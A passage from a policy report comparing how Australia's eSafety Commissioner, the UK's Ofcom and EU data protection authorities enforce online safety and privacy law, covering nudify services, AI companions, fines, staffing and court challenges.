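eSafety's reliance on requests without legal force has also caused it trouble in court. The case began with a post on X by a user named Baumgarten. Someone complained, and eSafety decided that the post did not meet the legal test for adult cyber-abuse but might break X's own terms of service. It used X's portal for legal requests to ask the company to review the post. X withheld the post in Australia and told Baumgarten that it had done so. eSafety also contacted Instagram, which left the post up.

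In February 2025 the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, found that eSafety's message to X was a decision that Baumgarten could challenge. eSafety appealed, and on 18 February 2026 the Full Federal Court upheld the tribunal's finding.

eSafety reads the ruling narrowly. It argues that the message was unusual because it went through a legal portal, referred to a section of the Act and led to the removal of the post. To see how often this combination had occurred, it reviewed the 1,292 alerts it had sent to Meta and X over the two years to June 2025. Most of the messages had gone through web forms of some kind, but in the samples that staff read, no alert to Meta cited the Act and only two alerts to X did. No other users had come forward with similar complaints. On this evidence few past removals are open to the same challenge. The review was eSafety's own, however,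 and a later court could give less weight to the portal and more to the fact that a government body asked for the removal.

By the time of the appeal ruling, eSafety had already changed its practice. Its template now states that any action by the platform is voluntary, and eSafety makes more use of the service provider notifications that the Act provides for. It sent 1,025 informal notifications about cyberbullying and adult cyber-abuse in 2024–25, but 118 in the second half of 2025. Service provider notifications rose from 151 in the full year to 200 in the half-year. If the second half of the 2025–26 financial year was like the first, eSafety's contacts with platforms under the two schemes fell by about 46 percent while complaints rose. The new procedure may not explain the whole fall, because fewer cyberbullying complaints met the legal test in those months.

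The ruling matters most for complaints that fall short of the test, because eSafety can then send platforms only an informal message. When material meets the test, eSafety can send a service provider notification, and platforms respond to these at least as well as to informal messages. In 2024–25 eSafety sent 219 informal messages about adult cyber-abuse, but only 123 complaints met the test, so many of the messages probably concerned posts that the Act did not cover.

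There is a good argument for letting users challenge informal requests to remove their posts. Parliament set a high threshold for adult cyber-abuse, and a regulator that gets posts below it removed bypasses that limit, even if the platform makes the final decision. However, victims would lose a quick remedy, and platforms remain free to remove whatever breaks their rules. The costs to eSafety would become serious if many users brought challenges, since informal requests are cheap only if they do not lead to hearings.

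Platforms are also becoming less willing to act on informal messages. Over the two years that eSafety reviewed, Meta removed at least some of the material after 81 percent of alerts and X after 66 percent. In 2024–25 eSafety achieved successful action in 78 percent of cyber-abuse complaints, short of its 80 percent target, and partly blamed growing resistance from some international platforms. It has told the Senate that more providers now wait for a formal notice. The informal method would therefore have become less effective even without the ruling.

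### Acting on services

eSafety learns of only a small part of the harm from AI through complaints. It received 100 reports about digitally altered intimate images in the nine months to March 2026, up from 35 a year before. Two nudify websites alone received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia in 2025. Visits don't show how many fake images were made, but the gap between visits and reports is large enough to explain why eSafety also acts against the services.

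The commissioner's main tools are industry codes and standards. Industry associations draft codes for eight kinds of business, including social media, websites, app stores and search engines. The commissioner registers a code if it offers enough protection and can write a binding standard if it does not. Seventeen codes and standards were in force by May 2026. One set requires services to act against the worst unlawful material, chiefly child abuse images and terrorist content. A newer set, most of which took effect on 9 March 2026, requires them to keep children away from pornography and other adult material.

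When a service breaks a code, eSafety can issue a formal warning or a direction to comply, an order to obey the code within a set time. *Notice Directing Compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2026), one such direction, was issued under section 143(1) of the Act and states that the commissioner is "satisfied" that the provider has broken the code. eSafety does not have to prove the breach in court first. If the provider ignores the direction, eSafety can ask the court for a penalty. Its documents put the maximum at A$49.5 million until mid-2026, and the communications minister has quoted a more recent figure of A$54.6 million. eSafety can also fine a company through an infringement notice or accept a promise that a court can enforce. It cannot ban a service, but it can ask the Federal Court to do so if the service has broken certain provisions twice and poses a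 significant risk to the community.

A transparency notice requires a company to answer questions about how it meets the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, and eSafety publishes what it learns. The expectations themselves are not enforceable, but a company that fails to answer risks a penalty of up to A$825,000 for each breach.

This work depends on a small staff. At the end of April 2026, eSafety had 11 formal investigations open under the codes and standards, up from seven in January.

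### Nudify services

eSafety's first case against a nudify provider used the standard on unlawful material. On 2 September 2025 it warned a company in the United Kingdom whose websites offered a "schoolgirl" option. Australian school students had used the sites to make fake nudes of classmates. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes*, a public register, lists a failure to disrupt and deter child sexual exploitation material among the breaches. By 27 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued enforcement action against technology company* (2025), the company had restricted access for Australian users to what were by then three services.

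A new owner later relaunched the three services in Australia, this time with age checks. In its next case, eSafety used newer codes that require services that can generate sexual images to verify that users are adults. Soon after the codes took effect, it wrote to an Argentina-based provider, which did not reply. On 19 May 2026, eSafety issued a direction to comply and gave the company 14 days to introduce age checks. eSafety (2026) said this was its first enforcement action under the new codes and came after Australian traffic to the service had risen sharply, to nearly 40,000 visits a month.

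The service and two associated ones withdrew from Australia, as eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts* describes. Their landing pages remained visible, but Australians could no longer log in. MLex's *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says* (2026) dates the announcement to 26 June. By then eSafety had sent another company a direction, dated 16 June in the register, and the company had promised to comply within three weeks.

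| Case | Formal step | Result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK nudify provider | Warning, 2 September 2025 | Australian users blocked, announced 27 November 2025 | 86 days |
| Argentina-based nudify provider | Direction to comply, 19 May 2026 | Three services withdrawn, announced 26 June 2026 | 38 days |
| Four AI companion companies | Transparency notices, October 2025 | Published findings, 24 March 2026 | about 5 months |

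These results were fast, particularly against overseas companies, and eSafety got them without going to court. The times do not include the earlier stages. The standard behind the first warning had been in force since December 2024, though eSafety gave companies a grace period until June 2025. The direction to the Argentina-based provider came 71 days after the new codes took effect.

eSafety announced in June 2026 that the seven nudify services Australians used most had either withdrawn or taken steps to comply. Together they had once received hundreds of thousands of visits a month. Inman Grant had predicted after the first withdrawal that it would have "a tangible impact" on the number of schoolchildren who became victims. No published figures yet confirm this. Some users may have moved to smaller sites or disguised their location. The rise in reports of altered images does not settle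 the matter either, because publicity and school campaigns encouraged victims to report.

The law also leaves a gap in protection for adult victims. The rules on unlawful material cover sexual images of children, and the newer codes only keep children from using the services. A nudify service that checks its users' ages can therefore comply with the codes while adults use it to make fake nudes of women they know. eSafety can seek the removal of a particular image afterwards, but it told the Senate in 2026 that it could not use the codes against systemic abuse of adults. The government announced in September 2025 that it would act against nudify tools, and in April 2026 it committed to giving eSafety the power to order the removal of such apps and websites.

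### AI companions and the November 2026 action

AI companions are chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner. In October 2025 eSafety sent transparency notices to four companies that provide them: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. Their answers, published in March 2026, showed that none had robust age checks. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users who wrote about self-harm to crisis support, and Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to user safety. eSafety also surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17. It found that 8 percent had used an AI companion and estimated that this represented around 200,000 children across Australia.

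Some of the companies acted before eSafety published its findings. Chub AI withdrew from Australia on 1 October 2025, while eSafety was still in contact with it about the questions. According to eSafety, Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians in early 2026 and removed the chat function for under-18s. The timing suggests that the inquiry influenced at least Chub AI, but a company that operates worldwide may have had other reasons for such a change. The notices could not require any safety measure, but the new codes have been able to since March 2026, so eSafety could now follow up the same findings with a direction to comply.

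To apply the codes, eSafety relies on each company's own assessment of how risky its service is. By May 2026 it was asking the most popular AI and companion services for their risk profiles. On 6 November 2026 eSafety recorded in the register a breach by an online service that had neither carried out risk assessments nor supplied its risk profile on request. eSafety withheld the service's name on public safety grounds and did not say whether it uses AI. The breached code covers services through which people communicate, such as messaging apps and games.

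Because the breach is procedural, eSafety did not need to show that a child had seen anything harmful. Such cases are therefore quicker to prove than cases about content. But completing a risk assessment does not in itself protect anyone, and a company can understate its risks.

### Pressure through app stores

eSafety has little direct hold over a small foreign company with no office or assets in Australia. In the case of OmeTV, an app that connected strangers at random for video chats, it got round this by going to the companies that distributed the app.

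On 20 August 2025 eSafety formally warned OmeTV's Portuguese owner for breaking the standard for communication services. The app lacked adequate safety features, including measures to stop adults contacting children. eSafety then wrote to Apple and Google about the breach. A separate code requires app stores to take appropriate action when an app breaks Australian law. Both companies removed OmeTV from their stores, and the owner then blocked Australians from its website.

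The method works because it puts pressure on Apple and Google, which have large businesses in Australia and face penalties of their own if they disobey a direction to comply. The Portuguese company could perhaps have ignored a penalty. After further talks with eSafety, Apple also removed or issued warnings to more than 100 similar video chat apps and closed the accounts of dozens of developers.

eSafety has tried something similar with AI models. It warned Hugging Face that Australians were downloading models from its site to make child abuse material, including images of real children. By November 2025 the company had changed its terms so that everyone who uploads a model must take steps to reduce that risk, eSafety announced. Hugging Face must enforce those terms when it learns of a breach, and eSafety can act if it does not. This is weaker than the removal of an app, because people who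 have already downloaded a model can keep using it.

Nudify services are harder to reach in this way because many are websites, which do not need an app store. For websites, the nearest equivalent is a search engine. eSafety has said it could issue delisting notices to search engines if a nudify service ignored a direction. In June 2026 it was examining whether app stores and search engines were meeting their duties regarding such services.

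### Companies that go to court

Larger companies have been more willing to go to court than the providers of nudify services, which gave in without a case. In a February 2023 notice, eSafety asked X about its measures against child sexual exploitation, and it later fined the company A$610,500 over its response. X did not pay and asked the Federal Court to review the fine. The court dismissed the challenge in October 2024, and X lost again on appeal. eSafety fined Telegram A$957,780 after it answered a notice 160 days late. Telegram did not pay either and went to court, but later dropped the case.

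eSafety has also had setbacks. X challenged another notice, which included questions about how Grok prevented terrorist material, and the Administrative Review Tribunal sent the decision back to eSafety to reconsider. In 2025 X persuaded the Classification Review Board to lower the rating of a video of the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk. eSafety had ordered Meta and X to remove the video and had to revoke both notices.

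These disputes slow other work. Since an earlier legal challenge by X, over footage of an attack in the Sydney suburb of Wakeley, eSafety has relied more on the Classification Board and less on its own judgement of whether material is illegal. A priority ruling can take five business days and a standard one 20, according to eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026) for a February hearing, and the board does not work outside office hours. Referral provides a second opinion on whether material is illegal, but a violent video can spread widely before the board rules. Legal costs also contributed to an operating loss of A$5.6 million in 2024–25.

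In July 2026 eSafety went to court again over Telegram, this time for alleged failures to detect and remove terrorist material. The gaming platform Roblox, which had promised eSafety better protection for children in June 2025, settled with a formal undertaking in August 2026. eSafety's penalty case against X, filed in December 2023 over the unpaid fine, was still before the Federal Court in May 2026, more than three years after the original notice.

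## Ofcom and the UK Online Safety Act

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has no power to resolve individual complaints about online safety. A victim who wants an image removed has to turn to the platform, the police or a charity, whereas in Australia she can ask the regulator to get it removed. Complaints still help Ofcom decide which problems to look into. Since January 2026, according to Ofcom's *The Office of Communications Annual Report and Accounts* (2026), organisations that represent users have also been able to bring a "super-complaint" about a risky feature or a company's conduct, which Ofcom must answer within a fixed period.

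The Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to check that services have assessed and reduced the risks to their users. The Act covers more than 100,000 services and over 130 priority offences, according to *Making life safer online* (Griffiths, 2026). Oliver Griffiths, who leads Ofcom's online safety work, describes three ways of reaching so many companies. Ofcom gives guidance and digital tools to tens of thousands of low-risk sites. It directly supervises 40 of the best-known services, including some AI services, and sets each one its own list of changes. It investigates and fines companies that have no intention of complying. Griffiths argues that supervision often changes more for users, faster and at lower cost, than enforcement does. He also calls supervision the least visible part of the work, so outsiders have little evidence to test his claim.

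### From information notice to unpaid fine

A case often starts with an information notice, a binding demand for answers. Failing to respond is itself a breach, so Ofcom can fine a company for it without first establishing what is wrong with the service. Ofcom then opens an investigation, which can lead to the provisional notice described earlier. One notice can cover several failings. For example, the notice Ofcom sent in May 2026 to the provider of Fapello, a site that allows pornography, covered both missing age checks and an unanswered information request, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Fapello.com's compliance*.

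The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of the provider's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Ofcom can add a daily penalty to force compliance, though the amounts so far have been small. Kick Online Entertainment, which runs the pornography site Motherless, faced a penalty of £200 a day for up to 60 days for not answering questions, which adds at most £12,000 to fines of £830,000.

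Most fined providers have not paid. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee dated 6 October 2026, reports 31 fines against 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Two unnamed providers had paid £135,000 between them, less than 2 percent of the total.

If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. But most of Ofcom's early targets were small services based overseas. In those cases it has to find the people behind the company, serve papers on them and persuade a foreign court to recognise a British judgment. Some providers have incorporated in places where companies have to register little information, which makes the people behind them hard to find.

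Ofcom's last resort is a court order that cuts off a service's income from the UK or blocks access to it. Ofcom can apply for one only while the breach continues. A site that chooses to block UK visitors is no longer in breach, so it can leave its fine unpaid without risking an order, and reopen later. Griffiths suggested that Parliament allow orders for non-payment alone, and against services that have withdrawn but could easily return. He also proposed a lower threshold for interim orders, which now require nearly as much evidence as full ones. Another of his proposals would let Ofcom extend an order to copies of a blocked site without going back to court.

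Ofcom's enforcement can succeed even when a fine goes unpaid. AVS Group, which runs 18 pornography sites, introduced a new age-check process after Ofcom fined it £1 million, plus £50,000 for ignoring information requests. In September 2026 another pornography provider brought in age checks as Ofcom (2026) fined it £730,000. Age checks matter more for children's safety than whether the fines are paid, but when fines go unpaid, other providers have less reason to fear them.

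### Staff and fees

A minister told Parliament in December 2025 that about 550 full-time staff worked in Ofcom's online safety directorate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2025). Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that online safety had added 450 people to the organisation, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The lower figure may exclude staff who moved from other parts of Ofcom. On either count, the online safety workforce is about twice the size of eSafety's entire staff. The totals do not separate investigators from people who write codes, do research or supervise companies, so they cannot be used to calculate a caseload like the one for eSafety's complaint teams.

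Ofcom's online safety budget rose from £41.6 million in 2022–23 to £66.0 million in 2024–25 and £72.6 million in 2025–26. Part of the money pays for technical staff, who have studied generative AI search and tested defences against deepfakes. Ofcom has also planned an audit of X and Grok in which its researchers use their own accounts and devices, so that it need not rely on the company's description. Hiring took time, and in 2024–25 Ofcom spent more on temporary staff to cover short-term skills gaps in online safety.

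Until now Ofcom has paid for its online safety work out of fees for radio spectrum licences. Large online companies are due to take over the cost from 2026–27, under charging rules that Ofcom adopted in March 2026. Under the proposed thresholds, a provider pays if its qualifying worldwide revenue reaches £250 million, unless it earns less than £10 million in the UK (Digital Watch, *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*). Ofcom sets a single percentage for all paying companies by dividing the cost it has to recover by their combined revenue. It expected this to be between 0.02 and 0.03 percent, so a company with £1 billion in qualifying revenue would owe £200,000 to £300,000 a year. Ofcom planned to send the first invoices in September 2026, according to its *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026).

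Fees from large platforms will fund Ofcom's enforcement against small pornography and nudify sites, few of which are likely to earn enough to owe fees themselves. Fines go to the Treasury, so Ofcom's budget does not depend on collecting them.

### Cases opened and decided

Ofcom's totals are easy to misread because one investigation can cover many sites. By 13 October 2025, seven months after the first duties took effect, Ofcom had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps (Ofcom, 2025). By March 2026 the number of sites had reached 94, according to a minister's written answer on the *Online Safety Act 2023*. More than 80 of the sites under investigation that year were pornographic. Ofcom had issued 18 fines by the end of March and 31 by early October.

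Ofcom closes some cases without a finding because the provider leaves the British market. It publishes the dates of individual cases but no median time to a final decision. Four cases show how much the time varies.

| Service | Opened | Latest step | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undress.cc (nudify site) | May 2025 | Fine, November 2025 | 6 months |
| Nippybox (file sharing) | June 2025 | Closed without a finding, February 2026 | 8 months |
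| Suicide forum | April 2025 | Fine, May 2026 | 13 months |
| Im.ge (image sharing) | June 2025 | Revised provisional decision, July 2026 | 13 months, still open |

Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications closed investigation into Nippybox* (2026) notes that Nippybox had been unavailable in the UK since the month the case opened, so the harm to British users probably stopped long before the case closed. The forum is the more troubling example, because Ofcom took over a year to reach a decision on a site that Griffiths linked to more than 100 deaths in the UK.

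### A nudify site and 4chan

Ofcom's case against a nudify service grew out of its work on age checks. In January 2025 it started a programme to enforce the duty on pornography publishers to keep children out, and sent information requests to companies. Some responded by blocking British users. Itai Tech, which runs the nudify site Undress.cc, did not reply and had no effective age checks, so Ofcom opened an investigation in May.

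Shortly afterwards Itai Tech made the site unavailable in the UK. In November 2025 Ofcom fined the company £5,000 for not answering the information request and £50,000 for not having age checks, an amount that took the withdrawal into account. BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reports that the company had by then applied to strike itself off the UK register of companies.

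Itai Tech's site blocked local users without a court order, as in eSafety's first nudify case. It did so within weeks, while the fine took half a year. The legal basis was narrow, as it is under Australia's newer codes, because the larger fine penalised Itai Tech for letting children see pornography, not for the fake nudes themselves.

Ofcom's case against 4chan, an anonymous American image board, tests what the regulator can do when a foreign service refuses to engage, though the case is not about AI. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for not cooperating. *Porn site fined £800,000 for not rolling out age checks* reports that the company refused to pay. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it £450,000 for having no effective age checks and £50,000 for not assessing the risk that British users would meet illegal content there. It gave 4chan until 2 April to introduce the checks or pay £500 a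 day, and threatened a further £200 a day over the risk assessment.

If 4chan remains in breach, Ofcom can ask a court to block it. Ofcom threatened to do this to the suicide forum in May 2026, when it fined the forum £950,000. Ofcom could also fine an overseas image generator that ignored its letters, or ask a court to block it. Each round of fines would take months, and blocking, the step most likely to protect British users, would still need a court order.

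### Which AI services the Act covers

The Act applies to services on which users can share content or contact one another, to search engines and to sites that publish pornography. It has no separate category for chatbots or image generators, so an AI product is covered only if it fits one of these descriptions. A social network's duties cover chatbots that post on it, and a chatbot that searches the web can count as a search engine. A service that generates pornographic images must check users' ages, which is why Ofcom could act against Itai Tech. Ofcom has also taken action over age checks against Novi, which offers a chatbot that plays companion characters.

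A chatbot falls outside the Act if it only interacts with one user at a time, does not perform searches and produces no pornography except in text, even if it gives dangerous advice. An image generator can fall outside the Act for the same reasons. This gap affected the investigation of X that Ofcom opened in January 2026 over sexual images made with Grok. In February, Ofcom determined that xAI, Grok's developer, was outside its jurisdiction in that case, according to Digital Policy Alert.

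Parliament responded in part through the Crime and Policing Act, which became law at the end of April 2026. It lets the government bring more generative AI services within the Online Safety Act, as SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap* describes, but nothing changes until ministers use this power. Once Ofcom has written detailed rules, services will also have 48 hours to take down intimate images shared without consent, whether or not the offender used AI, and will have to report them to a central registry.

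Ofcom has used its existing powers against the spread of such images. In February 2026 it said it would fast-track a decision on "hash matching", according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom keeps busy with online safety investigations* (2026). This software computes a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image and compares it with those of known images. By September, Ofcom (2026) was warning companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place. Hash matching can stop a reported fake from reappearing on other sites, which eSafety's removals cannot do, but like the police database of abuse images, it cannot recognise a new fake.

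AI companions have received less attention. On 24 November 2026, Ofcom published a discussion paper and research on them, eight months after Australia's codes on adult material began to apply to such services.

### "Slow" and "reactive"

Both words appear in the notice for a September 2026 hearing in the Lords inquiry to which Griffiths wrote, the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026). Maeve Walsh (2026) had made a similar complaint in slides for a conference that March. She called Ofcom's approach to risk assessments, codes and the speed of enforcement narrow and cautious, and pointed to gaps over Grok and chatbots. She also noted that the full regime will not be in force until 2028, five years after the Act became law.

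Ofcom has fined mainly pornography companies and small sites, while in March 2026 it sent letters with four demands to the six services that British children use most, including TikTok and YouTube. It did not begin investigating Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, until September 2026, 14 months after the deadline for age checks on pornography sites.

Ofcom defends its pace by saying that it could not enforce rules before it had written them. Cheshire told MPs that Ofcom had spent a year and a half on codes, work that looks like inactivity from outside. Its annual report says that careful investigations take time but produce fair and robust decisions. The first argument is stronger for 2025 than for 2026, because the main duties on illegal content and children had been in force for over a year by the time of the hearing. The second is stronger for cases that companies are likely to fight in court.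 It does not justify delay in an emergency, and Griffiths himself suggested that Parliament consider a new power to make a company act on an interim basis.

Ofcom justifies targeting small services by arguing that obscure ones can pose the greatest risk of severe harm. The suicide forum and the file-sharing services that Ofcom pursued over child abuse images support this. But the policy also explains much of the unpaid £7 million, since small overseas companies are the hardest to collect from. Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, though they are also more likely to sue. Cheshire said that Meta had taken Ofcom to court three times, and that in the week of his hearing Ofcom had two lawyers in court against 50 for Meta, TikTok and X. He said Ofcom would need more resources, particularly for a coming ban on social media for children.

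Cheshire wants Parliament to judge Ofcom by outcomes and has promised to share metrics. The early metrics are mixed. The ten most popular pornography sites now all check ages, and visits to such sites from the UK have fallen by a third since July 2025. Ofcom has not yet established how much of the fall is among children, and Walsh's slides mention a surge in VPN use, which can make a British visitor appear to be abroad. At a hearing of the Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November 2026, the chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties to protect them began.

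## Data protection authorities: staff, caseload and fines

Data protection authorities (DPAs) in the European Union all enforce the same law, the GDPR, whereas Ofcom and eSafety each enforce their own country's law. The DPAs' records therefore show how far results can differ between bodies with the same powers. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and does not mention AI, but it covers any AI system that uses information about people.

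### Powers under the GDPR

A DPA can open an investigation after a complaint or on its own initiative, and it can demand documents and access to a company's data and premises. If it finds a breach, it can reprimand the company, order it to change how it handles data, or restrict or ban a particular use of data. It can also fine the company, in addition to these measures or instead of them, up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

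*Clarity in action*, the 2025 annual report of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national authorities coordinate their work, describes cases against a government department and a company. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined the Department of Social Protection €550,000 and ordered it to stop processing facial data from its identity registration scheme within nine months unless it could find a lawful basis. Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 because an algorithm had rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit ratings and the company had not properly explained the refusals when the customers asked.

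FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, concluded from its interviews in 2022 and 2023 that data protection authorities needed further tools, such as undercover investigations and the ability to fine organisations that refuse to cooperate. Ofcom can already fine organisations for refusing to cooperate, and has fined companies that ignored its questions.

### The one-stop shop

Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, the DPA of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases involving that company. The company then deals with one regulator instead of one in every country where it has users, but a complainant may have to depend on an authority in another country.

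For example, in 2018 the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net complained to France's DPA on behalf of 8,540 LinkedIn users (Colliander, 2026, *Linkedins 3,5 miljardersböter prövas direkt i högsta instans*). Because LinkedIn has its EU headquarters in Dublin, the Irish DPC took over as lead authority. In such a case the lead authority investigates, shares its findings with the other DPAs concerned, and then sends them a draft decision, to which they can object.

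If no one objects, the lead authority adopts the decision. If it accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft. If it rejects one, the dispute goes to the EDPB, whose ruling binds the lead authority. The lead authority then notifies the company, and the DPA that received the complaint informs the complainant. The DPC decided the LinkedIn case in October 2024, six years after the complaint. It found that LinkedIn had no legal basis for using members' data for behavioural analysis and targeted advertising, and fined it €310 million.

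Disputes between authorities sent noyb's two biggest cases against Meta to the EDPB before the DPC imposed fines of almost €1.6 billion in total. In 2025 the EDPB issued no binding decisions, which it presents as a sign of growing consensus. That year the authorities registered 414 new cross-border cases and reached 572 final decisions under the one-stop shop.

A DPA that cannot wait for the lead authority may take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months. After that, it needs the EDPB to order final measures.

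### Staff and caseload

FRA also expected new laws, including the AI Act, to add to the work of authorities that were already short of staff. Many authorities struggled to regulate new technologies. Staffing still varies widely between countries. Germany's federal and state authorities together have 1,083 staff, Spain's has 189, Ireland's 175 and Portugal's 36, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026). The site also reports staffing ratios that Diogo Duarte, a privacy lawyer, calculated for several countries. The table shows these ratios beside the EDPB's figures for fines.

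| Country | Inhabitants per member of DPA staff | Fines in 2025 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 30,700 | 4 | €530.8 million |
| Germany | 77,200 | 499 | €48.1 million |
| Belgium | 131,000 | 4 | €0.08 million |
| Spain | 260,000 | 324 | €45.2 million |
| France | 280,000 | 84 | €486.9 million |
| Portugal | 295,000 | 2 | €0.05 million |
| Italy | 443,000 | 190 | €15.0 million |
| Romania | 657,000 | 102 | €0.4 million |

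Ireland has almost ten times Portugal's staffing by this ratio. But the DPC is the lead authority for most of the large American technology companies in the EU, and their users live in every member state. Its 175 staff amount to one for every 2.6 million of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. That figure makes the DPC look more thinly staffed than it is, because it does not handle purely local complaints in other countries. Duarte himself called the comparison imperfect, since it leaves out cross-border caseloads and technical complexity.

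The ratio is also misleading for small authorities, because every DPA, however small its country, needs lawyers who can take a penalty case through the courts and people who can examine software. Spain and Portugal have similar ratios, but Spain's authority is five times larger and can have specialists for each task. It imposed 324 fines in 2025, while Portugal's imposed two.

In 2025, Portugal's authority opened 2,037 investigations and carried out 244 inspections, twice as many as in 2024. It also issued 254 warnings and opened 88 proceedings that could have led to fines. It blames the low number of fines on a shortage of staff, particularly specialists in penalty proceedings, and on the procedure. Parties must file paper originals and duplicates, which the authority's staff scan and return. In September 2025 it asked parliament to let it run the proceedings electronically. The authority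 hired 19 people that year but lost 11. It spent about €2.6 million of an initial budget of €3.7 million, so more money alone might not have produced more fines.

Spain's data protection system works, but demand on it is growing fast. The authority received 30,931 complaints in 2025, 64 percent more than the year before and about twice as many as in 2022. That is roughly 160 per member of staff, including those who do not handle complaints.

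*Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (noyb, 2025) disputes that resources are the main obstacle, noting that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62 percent in four years without a significant rise in fines. In 2023 the authority had almost €37 million to spend and imposed fines of €1.98 million. But a single year is a poor basis for this comparison, because in 2024 the authority imposed one fine of €290 million over transfers of drivers' data to the United States. Portugal's experience also suggests that staff and procedures can hold an authority back even when it opens many cases. The Dutch figures do show that a larger budget takes years to affect decisions, if it does so at all.

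### Fines in 2025 and the 1.3 percent figure

European data protection authorities imposed fines worth €1.146 billion in 2025, according to the EDPB. Its table by country adds up to €1.161 billion, a difference about equal to Poland's total. Ireland's four fines came to €531 million, almost all of it from a single penalty against TikTok for sending European users' data to China. France's 84 fines came to €487 million. The two countries accounted for almost nine-tenths of the money but 4 percent of the roughly 2,160 fines. Slovakia imposed a quarter of all the fines, at an average of about €865 each.

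The total value of fines thus depends on a handful of decisions, and the number depends on how readily a few countries issue small penalties. Neither is a good measure of how DPAs treat an ordinary complaint. noyb tried to measure this by comparing the number of fines with the number of cases, including complaints and the authorities' own investigations, in the EDPB's statistics for 2018 to 2023. On average, 1.3 percent of cases ended in a fine. The rate was highest in Slovakia, at 6.84 percent, and lowest in the Netherlands, at 0.03 percent. It was 0.10 percent in France and 0.26 percent in Ireland.

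A low rate of fines per complaint can come from an authority's reluctance to fine, but also from a large number of complaints. Spain's authority issued 378 fines and received 15,128 complaints in 2022, a rate of 2.5 percent. In 2025 it issued 324 fines and received 30,931 complaints, a rate of about 1 percent. Fines fell by a seventh, but the rate fell by more than half because complaints doubled. Authorities that issue small fines can also rank higher, which is why Slovakia comes first and France, with some of Europe's largest fines, comes near the bottom.

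noyb contrasts Spain's 378 fines with the 3.7 million speeding tickets that most of the country issued in the same year. A speed camera establishes the offence automatically, however, while a DPA has to hear the company and assess its legal arguments. noyb is more persuasive about simple breaches, such as a company's failure to answer when a person asks for her data. Authorities could handle many of these in a standard way, and few need a long investigation.

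In the authorities' defence, orders and settlements can also end a breach, and noyb's figure leaves them out. A settlement may fully satisfy a complainant who only wanted a copy of her data. The EDPB's report describes a data breach that affected Latvian municipalities, after which the country's authority fined their IT supplier €300,000 but reprimanded 42 municipalities and imposed obligations on them. The EU Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that a DPA need not fine every breach, and must choose a measure that is appropriate, necessary and proportionate.

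That argument would be stronger with numbers. The EDPB's table lists fines by country but not orders, reprimands or settlements, and a count of orders would not show how many companies obeyed them. noyb reports that in its experience most cases drag on for years before a settlement or dismissal, but as a group that brings complaints, it sees more contested cases than a typical complainant. noyb's 1.3 percent figure is a reliable sign that fines are rare, but it does not measure how often DPAs get a breach corrected.

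### Large fines in court

Most of the biggest fines go to court. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) put all GDPR fines up to January 2026 at €7.1 billion, of which Ireland had imposed €4.04 billion. Ireland has now imposed nine of the ten largest, according to the law firm CMS's *Executive Summary* (2026). Whether large fines survive therefore depends mainly on Irish courts, which have decided few such cases.

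| Fine | Decision | Position in court |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, €1.2 billion | Ireland, May 2023 | Meta's case against the EDPB ruling behind the decision pending in early 2026 |
| Amazon, €746 million | Luxembourg, July 2021 | Annulled in March 2026 and returned to the regulator |
| TikTok, €530 million | Ireland, April 2025 | High Court upheld the findings of infringement in 2026 |
| Google, €403 million | Ireland, September 2026 | Challenged in November 2026 |
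| LinkedIn, €310 million | Ireland, October 2024 | Supreme Court hearing expected in early 2027 |

Only the Amazon and TikTok cases have produced a ruling on the substance, too few to calculate a survival rate. The TikTok result was mixed for the regulator. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the High Court rejected most of the company's grounds of appeal, but by the end of June the DPC was reconsidering its ban on the data transfers (The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026)).

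Courts have both reduced and increased fines in smaller cases. In December 2025 France's highest administrative court cut a €32 million fine on an Amazon warehouse company to €15 million. A Danish appeal court raised the furniture company ILVA's fine from about €13,300 to €200,700 because it took the whole corporate group's turnover into account.

Amazon's €746 million fine resulted from another complaint by La Quadrature du Net to the French authority, in May 2018. Amazon's European business is based in Luxembourg, so that country's DPA, the CNPD, led the case. It decided in July 2021 that Amazon had no legal basis for using customers' data for targeted advertising without their consent. A lower court upheld the decision in March 2025. A year later, the Administrative Court confirmed nearly all the breaches but annulled the fine.

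According to PPC Land (2026), the court's first reason was that the CNPD had not examined whether Amazon was at fault. The EU Court of Justice had ruled in two cases in December 2023 that a DPA may fine a company only if it broke the law intentionally or negligently. A company is negligent if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it realised this. Those rulings applied to the CNPD's decision, made more than two years earlier, because the Court of Justice explains what a law has meant since it took effect. The CNPD conceded that it had never assessed fault. In its decision, it had accepted that the breaches were not intentional, but had used this only to set the amount of the fine.

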